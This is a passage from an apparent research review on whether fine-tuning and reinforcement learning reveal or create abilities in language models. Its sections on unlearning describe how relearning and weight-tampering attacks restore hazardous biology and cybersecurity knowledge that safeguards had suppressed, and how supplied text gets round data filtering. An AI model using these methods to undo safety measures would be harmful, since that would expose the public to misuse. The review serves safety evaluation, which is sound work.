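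This habit can distort an elicitation experiment. Suppose 60 of the 100 mushroom examples and 60% of the test questions have the answer A. A model that learned nothing about mushrooms could raise its test accuracy from 20% to 60% by always answering A. The fine-tuning would have neither revealed nor conferred an ability to identify mushrooms.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for, but later experiments point to a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the main result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

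Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning facts with codes lowered it by at most 4. If the training had instilled a general habit of answering without basis, the harm should have been the same in both cases. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects similarly, so that learning about Bergadena also changes what it answers about Milan.

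Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found a related kind of spillover. After training on a text that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, the effect was stronger when the model had assigned the key word a low probability before training. There was little spillover when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000.

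Damage to other answers is an unreliable sign that fine-tuning has conferred new knowledge. The random codes show that a model can take in a huge number of new facts with almost no damage. Damage can also occur when the facts are not new, since 50 passes over weakly known facts also lowered PaLM's accuracy.

Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues may be more useful to evaluators. They trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the table, held-out facts are known facts that were not in the training set.

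| Layers trained | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts. An evaluator could use this method to bring out stored facts with less risk of adding new ones. But it might not work for skills, since a new skill may not need much storage in the feed-forward layers.

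### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in their experiment. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model might still store such a fact. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe trained on its internal states.

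One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, perhaps because B58 is also a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability of being generated in three pairs, while the probe scored it higher in all eight. Across three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best measure based on output probabilities.

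The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. If the probe is reliable, sampling alone would have misclassified roughly one in six of the facts it labeled unknown.

The probe was trained on other questions, so it could not have memorized these answers. But picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it. A model that had stored only that an author was Norwegian might pick out the one Norwegian name. The model may therefore have stored some of the hidden facts only partly.

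Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts without using models' internal states, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Yet without reasoning first, these models could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of the facts. The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

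The Wikipedia text might sometimes have helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Their results with reasoning suggest that the measure does track whether a model has stored a fact. When reasoning models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they had apparently not stored.

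Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when they need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with turning reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. The filler contains no facts and the weights stayed the same, so this is a clear case of revealing knowledge the model already had. Real reasoning worked better than the filler, mostly because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer.

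*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also teach reasoning models to make better use of the facts they have stored.

Given these results, PaLM may already have stored some of the facts it seemed to learn from scratch in the 2024 experiment, and it may have kept some of the facts it seemed to forget. Kaplan and colleagues likewise suggest that some of the damage they measured may be to recall rather than to the stored facts.

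### Judging its own uncertainty

Kang and colleagues' model could say "I don't know" at roughly the right times on new questions, so something in it must have tracked how familiar a question was. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests whether such an ability exists before anyone trains a model to use it. The experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with how widely it spread its probability over the options when it answered directly. In the other, the Delegate Game, it chose whether to answer a question or delegate it. According to *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), the game's design discourages models from relying on superficial signs that a question is hard.

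Before any training on these tasks, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, and fine-tuning improved the match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although the training labels showed only whether to answer or delegate. Altering the model's internal states along directions linked to certainty changed its stated confidence but left its accuracy about the same. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* describes similar directions in a larger model. Steering along them changed how often that model delegated, but removing them had a weaker effect, so it probably has other ways to decide when to delegate.

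This is better evidence that fine-tuning revealed an ability than a rise in scores would be, because the researchers found a weak form of the ability before training. However, fine-tuning also added information about uncertainty to the internal states from which the model reports its confidence. Training therefore seems to have built much of the connection between the existing signal and the report.

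Other research finds less transfer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training a model to rate its confidence in single answers did not help it judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible explanation in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained 10 models to predict their own accuracy. Early in training, the models' predictions began to follow how strongly they favored one answer over the others, and this carried over to new subjects. Later, the predictions began to follow actual accuracy, but only on questions similar to the training data. On other subjects, the models remained overconfident about questions they consistently got wrong.

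The Llama-3.1-8B study compared the model's reported confidence with its uncertainty, not with whether its answers were right, so it supports the view that fine-tuning reveals an ability to report uncertainty. Models seem to mostly have to learn to recognize when a confident answer is wrong, and to learn this separately for each subject.

### Whether learning speed is evidence

At least when the facts are separate, there is good reason to expect a model to learn faster when fine-tuning reveals knowledge it already has than when fine-tuning confers new knowledge. The known facts share a question format, which the model needs to learn only once, but each unknown fact requires its own information.

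However, the 2024 experiment supports the inference less directly than it seems to. Gekhman and colleagues classed facts as known if the model already produced the answers, so it is not surprising that the model learned them quickly. The inference is more doubtful for facts that a model stores but never produces. One could test it by taking the facts classed as unknown through sampling, splitting them by whether a probe ranks the right answer first, and comparing how fast the model learns each group. If the model learned the stored facts as slowly as the others, slow learning would not show that a fact was new.

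The inference is even weaker for skills. A few examples can teach a rule that covers thousands of new cases, so a model can learn a simple skill quickly. Jain and colleagues' control model had never trained on plot twists, but it wrote them in almost a third of its stories after 30 steps of fine-tuning. An existing skill can also return slowly, as it did in the tiny models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from the start of training. Success on new questions rules out fine-tuning as the source of a model's knowledge of birthplaces, but not as the source of a skill.

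Many abilities that worry evaluators combine facts and skills. Breaking into a network, for instance, takes knowledge of particular software flaws and the skill to exploit them. Evaluators could fine-tune a model on some flaws and test it on unrelated ones. If it could describe the unrelated flaws, it probably knew about them before the training. But the training might still have taught it how to exploit them.

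## Recovering facts that were unlearned or never taught

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, such as private details or facts that could help someone build a weapon. They can try to do this through further training, called unlearning. Unlearning can easily stop a model from giving the right answers, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, as an ability does when researchers hide it behind a password. Researchers can check for this as they would with the musicians' birthplaces, by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and asking about others that nobody could infer from them.

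### Two hundred birthdays

Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 200 people, and its developer trains it to forget them all. An evaluator then fine-tunes it on 100 of the birthdays and asks for the other 100. If all 365 days are equally likely, each birthday carries

log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits

of information, so supplying 100 of them takes about 850 bits. Knowing Ann's birthday doesn't help anyone guess Bob's, so the training data contained none of the 850 bits needed for the test. A model that had really lost the dates would most likely get none of them right. If it gets 90 right, fine-tuning must have revealed dates that were already in the weights.

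This test doesn't need a limit on training, because no amount of training on Ann's birthday will teach a model Bob's birthday. A network with random weights would fail however long the evaluator trained it, so the test avoids the objection that fine-tuning can give any network any capability.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removing a fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with weights that were not predictably different. In symbols,

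*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *θ* stands for the original weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, and *Y* for the right answer. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much information remained by retraining Llama 3 8B on some facts and testing it on others. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

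- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from MMLU, grouped into categories that share little information
- questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help people misuse biology or attack computers, without the questions that overlapped or tested skills
- the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning

They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. One unlearning method, gradient difference, makes the unwanted facts less probable while training the model to keep other knowledge. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal states when it processes text on the unwanted topic. The third trains the model on wrong answers. The main results cover versions of the model that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to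 keep.

Deeb and Roger define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is about 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. Retraining on some of the historical dates brought back much of the model's accuracy on the rest, even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

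For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Accuracy with those two methods was therefore also below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model reached after the same retraining when it had never learned any of these birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. They warn that experiments on facts learned through fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

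They also tried the test on knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught invented birth dates to a model by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those dates by training only the second half. The first half did not change during suppression, so it still contained the information. Accuracy on the suppressed dates was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on others.

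Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden.

### Information in the weights and the ability to use it

Training a model on Ann's birthday could bring back Bob's. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to what facts have in common. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by losing that fact, or by losing some of its understanding of what "capital" means. When they trained a small Llama model to unlearn the fact about Paris, their measure of disruption was 84% as high for the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain as for the fact about Paris. Retraining on other facts can then repair what those facts share with the tested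 ones.

On this account, retraining may restore machinery that the model needs to state any birthday, though it doesn't supply Bob's birthday itself. The unlearned model would then resemble Lewis's glass that has B but lacks B′. The experiment shows that the information was in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model could have used it without a change to them.

If a prompt could draw out the facts, the unlearned model would still have had the ability. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompts with tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal states. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 versions of the model on the biology questions in WMDP. These are the percentage scores for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

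| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (a form of circuit-breaking) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering recovered far more than prompting did in the middle three rows. The method in the last row was more resistant, but it impaired the model's fluency. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

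Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers that might have contained some of the answers, so this was not a strict test with withheld facts. But tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, and so few examples seem unlikely to have taught the unlearned models most of what they had lost.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model lacks the ability to answer if no prompt can get it to, even if its weights contain the facts. But five ways of searching for prompts can't establish that no prompt works. Deeb and Roger note that hand-written prompts have recovered unlearned answers from RMU models. Fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what better prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompting attack in 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat undisclosed prompting attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of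 them.

### Newer unlearning methods

Sondej and Yang try to leave the shared machinery alone. Before each unlearning step, their method, CIR, removes the patterns that are common across the training texts, so that the step mostly affects what is specific to each fact. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combine CIR with a further method based on the same idea. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the other 20%. The table compares RMU with their strongest combination, again in percentages:

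| Questions | Original | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | New combination, before retraining | New combination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The new combination is a large improvement. Accuracy stayed within seven points of guessing after retraining, and the model's general knowledge score fell by less than 1.5 points, compared with at least 8 for RMU.

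*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar result with another method. A model retrained on two of five unlearned topics correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

It is less clear that the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues explain their result by how far the model's internal states vary in different directions. The share of an unlearning change that retraining reverses is approximately

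1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is the variance along a direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of a change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% of a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Older methods mostly alter the high-variance directions, which many facts share, while the new one targets the others.

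The formula explains why the changes are hard to reverse, but not whether they destroy the facts. A method that targets what is specific to each fact might erase the facts, or it might hide each one separately. Deeb and Roger's test could miss facts hidden this way.

### Models that never saw the material

A model that never learned the facts is a useful comparison, but training one at large scale is usually too expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several with 6.9 billion weights for *Deep Ignorance*. They first removed documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons, and the strictest filter discarded 8% to 9% of all documents. They also trained a model of the same size on about 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but scored at chance on questions about the filtered biology when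 they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. That is only about 1/1,800 of the number of tokens used in pretraining. They concede that anyone who can run that many steps could cheaply run more, though good training text might be hard to obtain.

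Fine-tuning on unrelated text distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on general encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their suppressed biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The training evidently undid the suppression without teaching the subject.

These experiments also show that a higher score on withheld questions doesn't always mean that facts have returned. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Among the cybersecurity questions, Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those where retraining had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others. Retraining may therefore teach a model how to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on deliberately false biology often raised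 the filtered models' scores, probably for this reason. They tried to limit the problem by dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Asking for a birthday without listing options would avoid the problem.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. As with the Kalamang grammar book, the supplied text let the models do something they could not do alone. Adding circuit-breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

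*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this weakness as still unaddressed. It also notes that human experts search their field better than novices do, so a model that knows a subject might use a search engine better than one that doesn't. Researchers have not directly tested this in large models. The test of answering a question from one abstract may overstate how well supplied text can replace knowledge, because completing a long project from scattered sources is much harder.

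Filtering also seems to work worse for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic content filtered out. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered text, and examples in the prompt could also elicit that behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or compliant takes no precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. A model can presumably learn rudeness from a handful of examples or infer it from ordinary text.

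### Learning from close relatives

The developers of Evo 2, which predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its pretraining data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on some of these viruses and tested it on others. When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the test species, the model soon predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless ones from pretraining. With only more distant relatives, its predictions improved by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another.

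The recovery among close relatives doesn't show that Evo 2 already contained knowledge of the withheld species. Related viruses have similar sequences, so the training data contained much of what the test required. The birthdays differ because one can't be inferred from another.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans helped it predict unseen ones better than fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria did. The improvement therefore depended on the choice of viruses, not just on more training. On another task, which involved a virus missing from the fine-tuning data, the model scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

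Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. On one prediction task, a simple probe of its internal states did about as well as a protein model trained without such filtering, but both did poorly. A probe of an ordinary Llama language model, not trained on genetic sequences, did about two-thirds as well as the Evo 2 probe. Much of the Evo 2 probe's success may therefore have come from the examples used to train the probe.

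Similarly, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at predicting those proteins but not others. Restoring the lost performance took more computation in larger models.

### Why skills don't fit the test

Skills such as addition pose the same problem as related viruses, but more severely, because the withheld examples follow the same rule as the training examples. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't cover an ability such as coding, because there is no obvious way to split it into parts that reveal little about each other.

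For a skill, evaluators would still need a matched control model. Filtering pretraining data can produce one when a subject appears in a limited set of documents. Removing every example of arithmetic or logical reasoning would be much harder, and a model trained on the remaining data would probably differ in many other ways.

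## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming are skills, so evaluators can't test them by withholding some of the facts. But a program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests, so researchers can let a base model attempt a problem hundreds of times and see whether it ever succeeds. If it does, reinforcement learning may only have made the model succeed more often.

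In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, usually with its reasoning, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the experiments below used an algorithm named GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

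Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must therefore succeed occasionally before training can reinforce right answers.

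### Success in *k* attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%, so a model that almost always fails on a single attempt is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

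Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the number *c* that are right, and use the estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no right one. With 10 samples, two of them right, and *k* = 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

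Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The study compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its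 trained version by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve. But a Qwen model distilled by fine-tuning on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Venhoff and colleagues drew the same contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation when they steered base models to reason.

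A right answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. They checked 25 GSM8K problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six such problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, excluding one unclear case.

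They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text's tokens are to a model on average. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more predictable solutions. This is weaker evidence, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because an average can hide a few decisive steps. If five tokens in a 1,000-token solution each had a probability of 1% instead of nearly 100%, the perplexity would rise by only about 2%, but the whole solution would become 10 billion times less likely.

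### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,000 guesses have a 63% chance of including the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a solution as a success only if the answer was right and the reasoning was sound. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used a smaller model to check each solution several times.

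The base model caught up by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024 when only sound solutions counted. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier tests, whose problems the base model could solve soundly within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

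Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. If half of a model's solutions are sound, and sound ones reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the average reward is 0.55. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of about +0.7 and unsound ones about −0.7, although the program checks only the final answer. The argument applies only if the model already produces some sound solutions, so it explains how they become common but not how a new kind could first appear.

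Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test. Other programming results conflict with this. According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported gains over its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent lead on recent programming problems.

### Longer training and new combinations

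Yue and colleagues' models may have trained too briefly. That idea was behind ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model could really explore. After longer training, the team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, so longer training doesn't settle the matter by itself.

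In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new skills in a setting where they controlled what the model knew. They invented 25 functions that alter strings of text and gave them meaningless names. One puts every character in quotation marks, and another removes repeated letters. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

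After reinforcement learning on problems with at most two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems did little better, with accuracy on three-function problems never exceeding 2.6%.

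On problems with one or two functions, the earlier model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve hide this kind of learning and do little to reward the model for learning anything new.

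Reinforcement learning on nested string functions improved performance on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number problems before this training and 35% afterwards. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

Reinforcement learning may also have produced part of the gain by undoing a habit of treating every problem as a single function. The model may have picked up this habit in the first stage of training, which used only single functions. After that stage, it ignored the nesting entirely in more than half of its failures on three-function problems. The low pass@k score before reinforcement learning doesn't rule this out, because a password-locked model may also fail almost every time without its password, even though its weights contain the ability.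 Pass@k measures what a model does with one particular prompt, so it would help to know whether adding solved examples of nested functions to the prompt could have produced the same improvement.

### What has to be there beforehand

In other experiments, too, practicing skills separately wasn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but they mostly failed on problems that required two of those skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

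It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills without having seen any combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Otherwise it had no effect, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Perhaps the results differ because Yuan and colleagues' model already solved a few nested problems, so the algorithm had some successes to reinforce.

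Results from models whose pretraining the researchers controlled fit this explanation. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contains some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can confer a capability. According to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, apparently an earlier account of the same work, the researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for replacing symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The base model rarely solved the hardest new problems even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model solved them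 reliably within 16. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data and could check every step. Fine-tuning the model on its own successes worked faster at first but soon stopped helping.

By Lewis's analysis, a model that has all the component skills for a problem but can't combine them lacks the disposition to solve it, so training the model to combine them confers a capability. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces methods unrelated to what the model could already do. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined the trained types of motion in new ways, but almost none that involved a fundamentally different type of motion.

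### The dispute in late 2026

Two papers from November 2026 reach opposite conclusions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) covers tasks in which a model takes a series of actions and receives a response after each one. With each of three training algorithms, the trained models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion weights, kept their lead over the base models as the number of attempts grew. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. The two pass@64 scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may be a single problem.

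Both findings could be right. In a task with many turns, the model gets new information from its environment as it works, whereas a model answering a mathematics problem learns only whether its final answer was right. Yue and colleagues suggested that such interaction might take models beyond the limits they had found.

Scale is another reason for caution about the early results. Most of the academic tests used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the training runs were small by commercial standards. Reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) cost $2.6 million and used thousands of chips in a single run. The early results are good evidence that training mostly reveals existing skills in short runs on familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but they are little evidence about runs of this size, with many kinds of task and repeated interaction.

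### Rewards from a coin toss

If rewards contain no information about which answers are right, they can't teach a model mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless got large gains from such rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
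| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model often gave these wrong answers itself, and many were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced partly correct reasoning. This explanation does not apply to random rewards.

Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 35.0% without. After training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose above 95%. Shao and colleagues then made the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, its score rose 15 points to 64.4%. This is strong evidence that most of the improvement came from revealing an ability the model already had. The same opening sentence lowered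 the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a feature of GRPO called clipping, which stops an update from moving a token's probability too far. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the previous value. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit, 72%, but can't reach the upper one, 108%. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones. The model therefore drifts toward what it already tends to do. When they removed clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

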